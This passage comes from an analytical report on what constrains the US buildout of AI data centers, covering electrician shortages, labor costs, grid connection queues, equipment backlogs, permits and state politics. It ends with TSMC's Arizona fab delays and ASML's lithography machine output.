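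A comment from an electrical contractor is more ambiguous evidence. *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026) quotes Justin Tinoco, the president of Rosendin, praising Crusoe's purchasing because equipment was on site waiting for his electricians to install it. If so, the speed of installation limited the electrical work, rather than the supply of equipment, and more electricians might have sped it up. But installation takes time even with a full crew, and Tinoco was describing a project he considered exceptionally fast.

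### Electricians per gigawatt

Staffing at Abilene can also help estimate whether the country has enough electricians. Rosendin's crew there peaked at about 1,800 craft workers. If Rosendin had kept that many on site for the 27 months from its start in July 2024 to the opening of the last buildings, the electrical work would have taken 4,050 person-years, or about 3,400 per gigawatt for the 1.2 GW site.

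The next step is to multiply by planned construction. Goldman Sachs expects US data center power demand to grow from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, according to The Planet Group, a staffing firm. That is an average increase of 17.5 GW a year.

17.5 GW × 3,400 person-years per GW ≈ 59,000 electricians

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025, so data centers would account for about 7 percent of them. The share would be about 10 percent if the first two phases have a capacity of 830 MW, as Rosendin reports, rather than the 1.2 GW that Crusoe reports.

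The estimate overcounts because the crew wasn't always at its peak and some of Rosendin's craft workers may not be electricians. But it also leaves out the other people who wired the equipment that Rosendin made off-site, and the electricians needed for power plants and substations. Scaling up from the staff of a single building would be much less accurate. PwC estimates that a data center of 250,000 square feet needs about 1,500 tradespeople, which would imply 24,000 for Abilene's 4 million square feet. The peak there was far lower, partly because crews could move from one building to the next.

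The national demand of 7 to 10 percent is concentrated in a few places. The United States has roughly one electrician for every 420 people. At that rate, a city the size of Abilene, with just over 100,000 residents, would have about 240. Rosendin's crew alone was more than seven times that number, so homebuilders there could lose most of their electricians even if the country had plenty.

Growth in data center construction would turn the local shortage into a national one. If the capacity added each year doubled annually and the labor per gigawatt stayed the same, data centers would need about 14 percent of today's electricians after one year and 29 percent after two. The bureau projects that the number of electricians will grow by 9 percent from 2025 to 2035, or about 74,000 people. The first doubling of data center construction would require four fifths of those additional electricians.

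### What it would cost to double wages

The IBEW, the main electricians' union, estimates that 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction cost goes to the electrical subcontractor. The subcontractor's bill can include cable, switchgear and other equipment as well as wages, so the estimate is of little use for judging the effect of higher pay. News articles often repeat it as the share that electrical work accounts for, which readers could easily mistake for the share spent on wages.

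Hours of work are a better basis for estimating the cost of labor, and the table gives a low and a high estimate. The low estimate uses only the 12,000 hours per megawatt that Bontigui and colleagues allow for fit-out. The high one assumes that Abilene's peak crew of 9,000 worked there for all 29 months, which certainly overstates the hours worked. Both assume that an hour of work costs $75, about twice the $35 wage in Abilene, to allow for overtime, benefits and travel.

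| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of on-site work per MW | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Labor cost per MW | $0.9 million | $2.7 million |
| Rise in building cost if labor costs double | 7% | 22% |
| Rise in total cost, including chips | 2% | 6% |

The table's building cost of $12.5 million per megawatt comes from the $15 billion venture at Abilene. Its chip cost of $30 million per megawatt is based on Bontigui and colleagues' depreciation of $500,000 per megawatt per month, over an assumed life of five years. Newer buildings may cost more and make labor a smaller share. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a ninth building at Abilene at $6.3 billion, and Converge Digest puts its capacity at up to 336 MW, or about $19 million per megawatt.

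Doubling everyone's pay would therefore add a few percent to the cost of a working data center. On the low estimate, the raise would pay for itself if the building opened two months sooner, because the owner would avoid two months of depreciation on idle chips. On the high estimate, the building would have to open more than five months sooner.

Whether higher pay saves time depends on where the extra workers come from. One developer can fill a crew within weeks by doubling the pay it offers, since electricians who now wire houses and offices can do much of the work. If all developers did this at once, they would draw more people out of homebuilding, but after that they would mostly take workers from each other, because the country would have no more electricians until apprentices finished training.

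### How fast the workforce can grow

Overtime is the quickest response to a shortage of tradespeople. A crew that goes from 40 to 60 hours a week works 50 percent more hours, though tired people get less done per hour. Better pay can also add labor faster than an apprenticeship, by keeping people from quitting the trade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 72,700 openings for electricians a year, of which only about 7,400 come from growth. The other 65,000 or so replace people who retire or change occupation. If higher pay persuaded a tenth of those people to stay, the country would gain about 6,500 electricians a year, enough to build roughly 2 GW of data centers.

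Apprentices also work while they learn. Wristen now hires teenagers straight from high school and told the Tribune that they make costly mistakes for four or five months before they become useful. The foreman in Data Center Frontier had 60 to 70 apprentices in his crew of about 250. If contractors raised the share of apprentices from 25 to 40 percent, the same experienced workers could lead a crew 25 percent larger. But they would spend more time supervising, and safety rules may not allow that share of apprentices everywhere.

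Past workforce growth has been slower than the industry now needs. The same contractor went from 600 electricians to more than 1,600 in nine years, an increase of about 11 or 12 percent a year, while computing capacity has been growing many times faster.

Technology companies are paying for courses that last weeks instead of years. Meta is funding America's Workforce Academy with ABC, and Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* puts the academy's budget at $115 million. In Houston, where the first group started on November 2, 2026, groups of about 20 are due to take a five-week course, according to BIC Magazine's *Powering the digital future*. One classroom running all year would train about 200 people, so training 59,000 in a year would take nearly 300 classrooms. As beginners, the graduates can carry materials, pull cable under supervision and free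 experienced electricians for harder tasks, but five weeks can't replace the apprenticeship that most states require or expect before they license anyone.

According to Fortune (2026), Google has given $10 million to a union-backed program for electricians and says this will help increase the number of electricians in training by 70 percent. Even if that happens, the first additional apprentices would take about four years to qualify.

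### Workers from elsewhere

Traveling crews made the Abilene project possible, and Texas is trying to attract more of them. Since November 2025, the state has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there, the Tribune reports. This helps Texas at the expense of those states. The workers also need housing. Average asking rents in Abilene rose 14 percent in the year to August 2026, according to CoStar's *Abilene, Texas, posts second-fastest apartment rent growth in US* (2026), and higher rents offset part of the extra pay that traveling workers earn.

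Factory production can ease the housing problem by moving work to where electricians already live. Rosendin's subsidiary for factory-built power equipment is in McKinney, near Dallas, so its workers don't need housing in Abilene. Bernstein reports that this arrangement greatly reduced the labor needed on site.

Immigration could increase the number of tradespeople nationally, but federal policy tends to reduce it. Foreign-born people make up about 35 percent of the construction workforce, according to Glass Magazine. In the AGC survey, 71 percent of firms reported no effect from immigration enforcement in the previous six months. Twelve percent said workers had left or stayed away because of actual or rumored raids, and 16 percent said subcontractors had lost workers. The AGC doesn't report these figures separately for data centers. Enforcement may affect licensed trades less than general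 labor, but a shortage of concrete workers can also delay a building.

Companies could also build in countries with more available workers. President Trump discouraged this in November, when he said American companies would face a "huge tax" if they built data centers abroad, according to Lebanon24, citing CNBC. The tax isn't yet law, but it would make more of the build-out depend on the American labor supply.

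State politics could change demand for tradespeople just as abruptly. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants to pause approvals for new data centers, and voters in the midterm elections backed other limits. A developer quoted by Townhall expects builders to rush to finish existing projects, which would make electricians scarcer for a while. If approvals then stopped, crews would be free to work in other states.

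### Records that would show labor causing the delay

A useful record would list, for each data center, the planned and actual date of each stage, the date power became available, the dates the main equipment arrived, and the planned and actual number of workers in each trade. Suppose a contractor planned for 300 electricians but found only 200, and the building opened in June instead of March. If the switchgear had arrived in January and the grid connection was ready in March, the shortage of electricians probably delayed the opening by three months. If the grid connection was ready only in June, the shortage did not delay the opening, even though the contractor would truthfully report it.

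Developers have records of what delayed construction but rarely publish them. Satellite images show when a roof goes on or a cooling unit appears, and company statements give opening dates. Neither shows whether a room was half-finished for lack of an electrician or a transformer.

Wages are indirect evidence of whether a labor shortage is slowing data centers. Idle chips are so expensive that a developer delayed only by a lack of electricians should be willing to pay far above the usual rate. In April 2026, the basic rate for electricians at Abilene was only modestly above the national median, which suggests that a shortage of them wasn't the main thing delaying that campus. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the basic rate leaves out allowances and guaranteed overtime and so can understate the premium, and because a crowded building can't always absorb a larger crew. The case that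 labor is the binding constraint would be much stronger if basic hourly rates at data centers rose to two or three times the national median while power and equipment were ready.

A pause in Texas would provide another test, because it could free thousands of electricians to work in other states. If data centers in those states then opened sooner, a lack of labor had probably been delaying them. If they still opened on their original dates, something other than labor had been limiting them.

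## Whether power, equipment and permits are the tighter limit

Even with enough electricians, a data center can't open without electricity, equipment and permission to operate. Labor shortages elsewhere in the supply chain may cause part of each wait, since workers also have to string the power lines and wind the transformers. But much of the delay comes from crowded queues, full order books and legal procedures, which more workers or better robots would do little to shorten.

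### Connecting to the grid

When a data center applies for grid power, the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they can't, the utility has to upgrade them before connecting the site. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry.

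Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. In April 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87 percent of it for data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" demand, which leaves about 100 GW. Two other counts are similar. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie finds almost 100 GW of planned capacity in Texas, according to Data Centre & Network News' *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (2026). Figures from the research firm Modo Energy, reported in Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, add up to about 120 GW. The realistic queue may therefore be about a quarter of the official one, but that would still exceed Texas's record demand of about 85 GW.

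Texas has tried to discourage speculative requests. A state law, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to show that they control their sites, pay at least $100,000 for the study and accept rules for cutting their consumption when the grid runs short. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings then started to slow, but the queue had still reached 474 GW by the summer.

Growth can continue despite a long queue, because projects that applied years ago keep reaching the front. S&P Global (2026) cites a forecast that data centers' demand for utility power would rise by 27.7 percent in Virginia in 2026, to 16.6 GW, and by 35.9 percent in Texas, to 13.5 GW. Each state would add about 3.6 GW, even though new applicants in Northern Virginia face some of the longest waits in the country. The queue matters most when demand rises faster than anyone planned for, because a company facing a seven-year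 wait can't get more power next year by applying now.

Transmission lines take even longer. An undated article, *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, puts the time for a line at about a decade and for a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five years. Labor probably explains little of the wait for a line. Even if lines took ten times as much skilled work as the CSIS study assumes, the lines for a gigawatt would need 500 person-years, less than a tenth of what the power plants need. A line crosses many owners' land and needs approval from several authorities, and a single refusal can force the builder to find a new route.

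### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Waits for electrical equipment have stabilized over the past year, but Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most critical items still take more than a year to arrive. Several large manufacturers, including GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric, have already sold the next three to four years of production of their main equipment lines. A single part can delay a whole transformer. For example, suppliers quote waits of three to five years for the bushings (insulated fittings) that the German company Reinhausen makes for the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage.

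New factories will ease the equipment shortage slowly, because expanding production takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

Some of the wait for large transformers comes from a shortage of skilled labor. Workers wind the coils mostly by hand, and tradespeople have to build any new factory. But a manufacturer that hired more winders would still have to wait for bushings, so training more winders would probably shorten the queue only a little. Robots could help more if they were good enough to build and staff whole factories.

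The gas turbine backlog stretches into the early 2030s, according to the same undated article. The three main manufacturers' reluctance to expand, described earlier, is a business decision. A turbine factory pays for itself only if demand lasts, and the manufacturers would be left with the cost if the AI boom ended. Cheaper construction would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### How long the largest sites have taken

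The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But GlobeSt (2026) reports that construction took from just over a year to about 3.6 years at the sites in Epoch AI's database. The first building at Abilene took 16 months, near the fast end of that range.

These times are partly estimates. Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing or construction to the first operation, which it dates from official documents or from images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. By default it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and it postpones that date if the equipment still isn't there. The method can therefore miss short delays in power or fit-out, though it catches long ones.

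Measuring construction time from land clearing also leaves out most of the wait for permits and power. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering the data center. Companies choose sites where they can get power quickly, as Crusoe did at Abilene, which already had a 200 MW substation. Fast construction at such sites doesn't show that power is easy to get elsewhere.

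Four projects show how plans slip.

| Project | Plan | Outcome | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (Crusoe) | All eight buildings by mid-2026 | Last two around November 1, by Epoch AI's estimate | None published |
| New Jersey (DataOne, for Nebius) | First 50 MW in 4 months | 10 to 11 months | Late deliveries, slow installation |
| Denton, Texas (Core Scientific, for CoreWeave) | First delivery by mid-2025 | Several buildings without chillers in late October 2025 | Permits, redesign for new chips, weather, construction problems |
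| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (STACK, for Oracle) | Operation in late 2026 | 2029, as Knuhtsen and colleagues forecast | Air permits, gas pipeline |

The New Jersey delay is the most likely to have involved labor. The building's shell went up very fast, but the fit-out, which needs the most skilled labor, took far longer. However, an executive on the project blamed suppliers for the first two months of the delay. The project was also still quick by the industry's standards, and the original plan came from a developer that had never built a data center in the United States.

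The reported delay in New Mexico was over air permits, not labor. Oracle's campus was to run on two private gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Above that level, a plant counts as a major source of pollution. State regulators found that one plant could emit as much as 521 tons and the other 388. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and moved their decision from April to July 2026. The plans for one plant didn't specify which turbines it would use, because that depended on which ones were for sale.

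In late April Oracle withdrew both applications and proposed fuel cells instead, which would emit only about 37 tons. Fuel cells would avoid the turbine shortage and most of the pollution, but they also need gas, and the site has no pipeline. The state had already refused to let one cross its land, and the pipeline company hadn't obtained clearance from the state's historic preservation office. In May federal regulators opened a full review and demanded a study of other routes. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues, who follow the filings, expect the first power in 2029.

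New records for the largest site also come at irregular intervals. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicts that no site will have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth would then return to the earlier trend as campuses in Iowa and Louisiana open. Such a gap could result from delays or simply from the timing of a few very large projects.

### The claim that half of the data centers due in 2026 would be late

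In spring 2026 several news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel half of the US data centers due that year. The claim began with a forecast that the research firm Sightline Climate published on February 24 in *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026). Sightline counted about 140 large projects due in 2026, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. Delays had affected 26 percent of the capacity due in 2025, and another 10 percent of projects had quietly moved their opening dates. Wang concluded that "it wouldn't be surprising" if 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 capacity was late.

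The forecast covered the whole world, as Sightline Climate (2026) confirmed in a press release and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) correctly reported. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. It reported about 12 GW due in the United States and 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the stronger claim about cancellations to news sites that covered that article. TechSpot (2026), for example, wrote that 30 to 50 percent of AI data centers planned for the United States would be "delayed or canceled". It also put the capacity with no sign of construction at 16 GW, but Sightline's figure was 11 GW.

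Sightline's own numbers imply more delay than it predicted. If 11 of the 16 GW showed no construction in February, and building takes 12 to 18 months, almost 70 percent should be unfinished at the end of the year. Either Sightline predicted too little delay or it missed a lot of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that it missed construction, because the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under way. But they don't say that all of that capacity was due in 2026, so the comparison is inconclusive.

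SemiAnalysis argues more convincingly that many of the late projects Sightline counted were announcements by new developers with no customer, financing or equipment on order. One company promised the first 300 MW of a 5 GW campus in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. SemiAnalysis had never expected such projects in 2026, so between December and June its year-end forecast changed by only about 1 percent for sites that cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites they rent. This is a forecast, not a count of what opened, and the firm has a commercial interest in defending it.

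The full count won't be known until the year ends, but even the worst case in Sightline's forecast would mean growth. Latitude Media (2026) reports that 16 GW was nearly triple what the industry built in 2025, so if half of it slipped, developers would still open about 40 percent more capacity than the year before.

Statistics on announced projects are generally unreliable. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that, according to Wood Mackenzie, developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. Wood Mackenzie's next report put additions in early 2026 at 36 GW and called that a 19 percent fall, which implies about 44 GW for the last quarter of 2025, not 25 GW. The firm must have revised its count or changed what it includes.

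Forecasters still expect large shortfalls. Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity would open in the next two years (Martucci 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Some shortfalls have nothing to do with construction. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2 GW because of disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs, according to Sightline Climate (2026).

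### What AI companies can pay for power

The main reason to think power won't stop the buildout is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At the depreciation rate given earlier, that hardware loses about $6 billion in value each year. Epoch AI's figures imply that a site with 1 GW of server power needs about 1.5 GW in total, including cooling and other overheads. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run it all year would cost about $770 million. Paying twice that price would raise the yearly cost of hardware and electricity by about 11 percent.

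By comparison, leaving the installed chips without power for a year would waste $6 billion, enough to cover the higher price for almost eight years. Waiting often costs less than that, because a company that expects a delay can order its chips later and lose a year's profit from them instead of a year's depreciation. Few other electricity users could pay so much to get power sooner.

But high bids don't immediately create more equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue, which shuts out companies with less capital. This helps the richest AI companies at the expense of other buyers, but it helps the AI industry as a whole only while the industry can take equipment from buyers outside it. According to Wood Mackenzie, developers have already signed construction or power contracts for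 195 GW, about 26 percent of US peak demand in 2025. If developers build even half of that, they will need far more equipment than they can get by outbidding others.

Money can't remove every obstacle. Oracle could afford fuel cells for its New Mexico campus but couldn't pay to get past the pipeline review. Such obstacles help keep finished data centers scarce. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction.

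### Ways around the grid

On-site gas is the most popular alternative to a grid connection. Cleanview estimated in October that developers had 110 GW of it underway, up from 20 GW in the summer of 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*. A company that already has turbines can build a plant quickly; work on the 360 MW plant at Abilene took about 13 months. On-site gas is also affordable, since if a plant cost $3 billion per gigawatt, supplying 1.5 GW would add about 10 percent to the $44 billion cost of the data center.

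Much of the 110 GW will probably never operate. Sheldon Kimber, who runs Google's power developer Intersect, told Latitude Media that inexperienced teams had filled the project pipeline "largely with trash". The turbine backlog will limit the rest. Sites that depend on gas are also vulnerable to fuel prices and gas pipeline capacity, which Anthropic listed as risks when it filed to go public.

Reliability is another problem. The power demand of AI chips can change by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains generators. Turbines have cracked at xAI's Colossus campus in Memphis, where the company added Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. At a Virginia data center that runs on its own gas plant, a power failure this summer forced the operator to use diesel generators for almost 24 hours.

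On-site plants also increase the need for skilled labor. At the CSIS study's rate of 6 person-years per megawatt, building 110 GW would take 660,000 person-years. Jon Parella, who runs the battery company TerraFlow Energy, told Latitude Media that maintaining the plants takes mechanics who can repair gas engines and service them every year. A developer that leaves the grid queue may get power years earlier, but it has to compete for more workers who are already hard to hire.

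Solar power with batteries avoids the turbine backlog and needs no fuel or air permit. But solar panels in a sunny place produce only about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a 1 GW data center would need at least 4 GW of panels and enough batteries to last the night. Wood Mackenzie finds that renewables and batteries make up 38 percent of capacity at sites whose owners have disclosed their power plans, compared with 48 percent for gas. Renewables and batteries probably supply less than 38 percent of the electricity, because panels are idle at night and batteries only store power.

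Another option is to help the utility, as Meta is doing by paying for Hyperion's gas plants. Oracle is providing batteries to DTE, a Michigan utility, to help meet Oracle's demand. Developers also buy land that already has a grid connection or will soon get one.

The cheapest option may be to accept occasional interruptions. A utility needs enough plants and lines for the busiest hours of the year, so it has spare capacity at most other times. A data center that agrees to switch off or use batteries during the busy hours could connect before the utility builds anything new. Wood Mackenzie reports that some utilities now offer such interruptible service, so developers have to choose between a fast connection and a guaranteed one. Switching off for 100 hours a year would waste about 1 percent of the chips' time, worth about $70 million per gigawatt, which is very little compared with the cost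 of a year's delay. Interruptible service also requires no extra construction labor if the existing plants and lines suffice. But it can't help where the local line is too small to carry the power at any hour.

### Texas and the November votes

Paying more for electricity can also create opposition, because households fear that data centers will raise their bills. S&P Global reports that in April 2026 a bipartisan group of governors urged PJM, the largest US grid operator, to protect customers from those costs. Opposition has grown since then.

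In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that bans on data centers hardly mattered. Legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums, but the four Indiana counties that Knuhtsen and colleagues name as having passed one had no data centers. Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Their argument became weaker two months later, when the opposition reached Texas, which has about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States.

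On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott temporarily halted new data center connections to the Texas grid and ordered an audit of the projects, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*. He later temporarily stopped the state from issuing air permits for them. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) dates the permit pause to September and reports critics' complaints that the measures had no clear timeline or enforcement and didn't apply to most mid-size projects.

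Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised to stop all data-center approvals until the legislature passes new protections. She takes office on January 19, and the legislative session lasts until May 2027. John Hall, who heads the Houston Advanced Research Center, says an extended pause is largely within the governor's authority. Ending the industry's tax breaks would probably take votes from Republicans, who control the state Senate. They may be willing, since a majority of senators have already signed a bill with new rules on cooling, water, tax breaks and the grid, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

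The moratorium would take years to have much effect on what opens in Texas. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval. Modo Energy counts 25 GW under construction in Texas and another 4.6 GW with permits. If the state's data centers add about 3.6 GW this year and the additions then double every year, those projects would cover the growth until 2029. Modo's Brandt Vermillion told Zeitlin that if the moratorium spares permitted projects, a chip shortage should worry people more. Investors were less calm, and shares in Sterling Infrastructure, a Texas construction company, fell 32 percent within days of the election.

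Voters elsewhere restricted data centers directly. On November 3, communities in 10 states decided 41 local measures, and 40 of the results favored new limits or requirements, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of 44 restrictions nationwide, 21 of them in Ohio.

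*10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (The New Republic, 2026) describes local votes and counts only about six outright bans on construction, so its headline is wrong to claim that all 10 states voted to ban data centers. Many of the measures instead limit electricity use, typically to 25 MW, or last only a few months. But a 25 MW limit excludes any large AI data center, since a single building at Abilene uses about four times as much.

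State law often protects projects that already have permits from later rule changes, so larger projects tend to be more exposed to new restrictions. Wood Mackenzie finds that 53 percent of US projects are past the permitting stage, but these account for only 32 percent of planned capacity. The average project that still needs a permit is therefore more than twice as large as the average project that has one.

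Developers can often move a project to another site. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how companies hold land in several places, withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose, and apply again where approval is more likely. This gets harder as more places adopt limits, and few other countries could host the whole buildout. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW would be about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

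AI could draft permit applications and run grid studies faster, but it could also help opponents write objections. Better robots wouldn't help with any of this, because a site built by robots would still need an air permit, a pipeline route and local consent. New laws could even keep robots out. Bickerton (2026) reports in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* that Hinojosa wants data center companies to "hire skilled, licensed, union labor". Depending on how legislators wrote such a rule, a company might need human electricians in Texas long after machines could do the wiring.

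## Chip factories and the machines inside them

A data center that has power and permits still needs chips, and the fabs that make them usually take longer to build than data centers. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States says an advanced fab costs $10 to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Each cubic foot of air in the fab's clean room can contain at most 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger. Specialized crews install hundreds or thousands of machines there and connect them to power, gases, chemicals and water.

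A newly finished fab makes few good chips at first. It takes wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips, through thousands of steps, and a fault in any step can ruin a chip. The yield is the share of chips that work. Raising it from 35 to 70 percent doubles output with the same machines, but the Samsung engineer writes that the most advanced fabs have historically needed one to two years of trial production to reach a good yield. By comparison, bringing 50,000 finished chips into service at Abilene took three months.

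### The delay at TSMC's first Arizona plant

TSMC began building its first Phoenix fab in April 2021 on a schedule that Mark Liu, then its chairman, called aggressive, KTAR reports. The company planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 Liu moved the date to 2025 because TSMC lacked workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip plant, according to *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023). TSMC sent hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan to help. Crews had already finished the shell, according to EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*, so the company's complaint was about a shortage of equipment installers rather than builders.

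The unions rejected this account. Aaron Butler, who led a council representing more than 15,000 construction workers, wrote that Arizonans had been building Intel's fabs for 40 years and that the unions had supplied every hour of labor TSMC asked for. Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers* also reports that he accused TSMC of wanting an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union petitioned lawmakers over TSMC's plan to bring about 500 people from Taiwan. TSMC replied that it had sent only a limited number of specialists for a critical phase, according to FTV News.

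Both accounts could be accurate. The unions may have sent all the pipefitters and electricians TSMC requested, but few of them may have installed the particular machines it uses before. According to NTD, Peter Wennink, then the head of ASML, said a few places, mainly Taiwan and Korea, had refined the skill of building fabs over decades.

The delay may have had other causes too. Fortune (2023) describes clashes between trainees and TSMC's veteran staff over the company's top-down management, and suggests that a weak chip market may have contributed. According to TechPowerUp, the research firm TrendForce blamed union protests and unfamiliar safety rules as well as a shortage of installers.

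TSMC later reached an agreement with the unions but still cited a shortage of skilled workers when it postponed its second Arizona fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. This makes it less likely that the original complaint was only a bargaining tactic. However, Construction Dive (2023) reports that TSMC also cited problems securing government funding, and a company seeking subsidies has a reason to emphasize its difficulties.

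### Later plants in Arizona and Japan

In April 2026 TSMC said the building for its second Arizona fab was complete (ABC15, *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline*). By mid-October crews were installing machines, and TSMC expected production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its latest plan (UDN, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). Machines are due to start arriving at the third fab in September 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

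| Arizona fab | Construction | Machine installation | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Began in April 2021 | Under way in July 2023 | Planned for 2024, then for 2025 |
| Second | Building complete by April 2026 | Under way in October 2026 | Planned for 2026, then for 2027 or 2028, now for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | Under way by January 2026 | From September 2027 | Mid-2028 if start-up takes as long as at the second fab |

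TSMC's first two Arizona fabs share a site, a labor market and most of their rules, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of experience. In July 2023 the first fab was already receiving machines, and its revised schedule put production at least 17 months later. The second should start production only 9 to 11 months after installation begins. If TSMC keeps to that plan, experience is probably much of the reason. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) credits TSMC's growing familiarity with local suppliers, regulations and project management. But it adds that TSMC is hiring more American specialists in clean-room systems, so the supply of skilled people still matters.

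Hartware also reports that TSMC now builds fabs abroad in four or five quarters instead of six. That time can only cover part of the work. Construction of the third Arizona fab had begun by January 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*, so at least 20 months will pass between the start of construction and the arrival of the first machines.

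TSMC told reporters in 2023 that an advanced fab of this size typically takes two and a half to three years to build. The revised schedule for the first Arizona fab allowed at least 44 months until production, which suggests that building in an unfamiliar place added about a year.

A comparison with Japan is a rough test of whether American labor and rules explain the difference. TSMC had also begun building its second Japanese fab by January 2026 and expects production there in 2028, about when the third Arizona fab should be ready. Judging by those dates, Arizona no longer looks much slower. But the comparison is weak because demand affects both schedules. TSMC had said the Japanese schedule would depend on its customers and the market, and American customers had urged it to bring the second Arizona fab forward.

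Labor and permit problems were still slowing TSMC's plans in the United States in June 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* (2026). A month later TSMC promised at least four more Arizona fabs, raising its American commitment to $265 billion, according to James's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026). If TSMC builds several of them at once, it will need more experienced installers than it has needed so far.

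### One supplier of lithography machines

More installers can't help if the machines haven't arrived. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are used to make leading chips, cost about $300 million each and take 12 to 18 months to arrive, according to the Samsung engineer.

The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some passages and 65 a year in others. Only the annual figure is right. *Financial performance*, from ASML's annual report, lists 48 EUV machines sold in 2025, and ASML (2026) gives its 2026 capacity as around 65 of the standard type. The quarterly figure fits ASML's sales of all new lithography machines, which the company put at 66 for the third quarter of 2025. ASML can therefore make only about one-fourth as many EUV machines as the engineer's quarterly figure implies.

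| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | Sold |
| 2025 | 44 | Sold |
| 2026 | About 65 | Capacity |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under study in July 2026 |

ASML also sold two machines of a newer, more precise type in 2024 and four in 2025.

In October 2026 ASML said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 wouldn't fully meet demand, according to *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Customers were already placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2030.

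Construction doesn't seem to limit ASML. The planned increases need no new clean rooms, according to StatementDog's transcript of the company's July call with investors, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML would have to coordinate any further increase with its suppliers, which number 5,100 according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Some suppliers may need new buildings, but many of their parts also require rare skills and equipment.

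Fabs can also get more output from each machine. A new machine due in early 2027 will process 13 percent more wafers an hour (260 instead of 230), and ASML sells upgrades that speed up machines already installed. TSMC is converting equipment from an older process to make 3-nanometer chips, one of its most advanced kinds. These measures raise output sooner than building a new fab would, and they require much less construction.

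### What faster thinking could change

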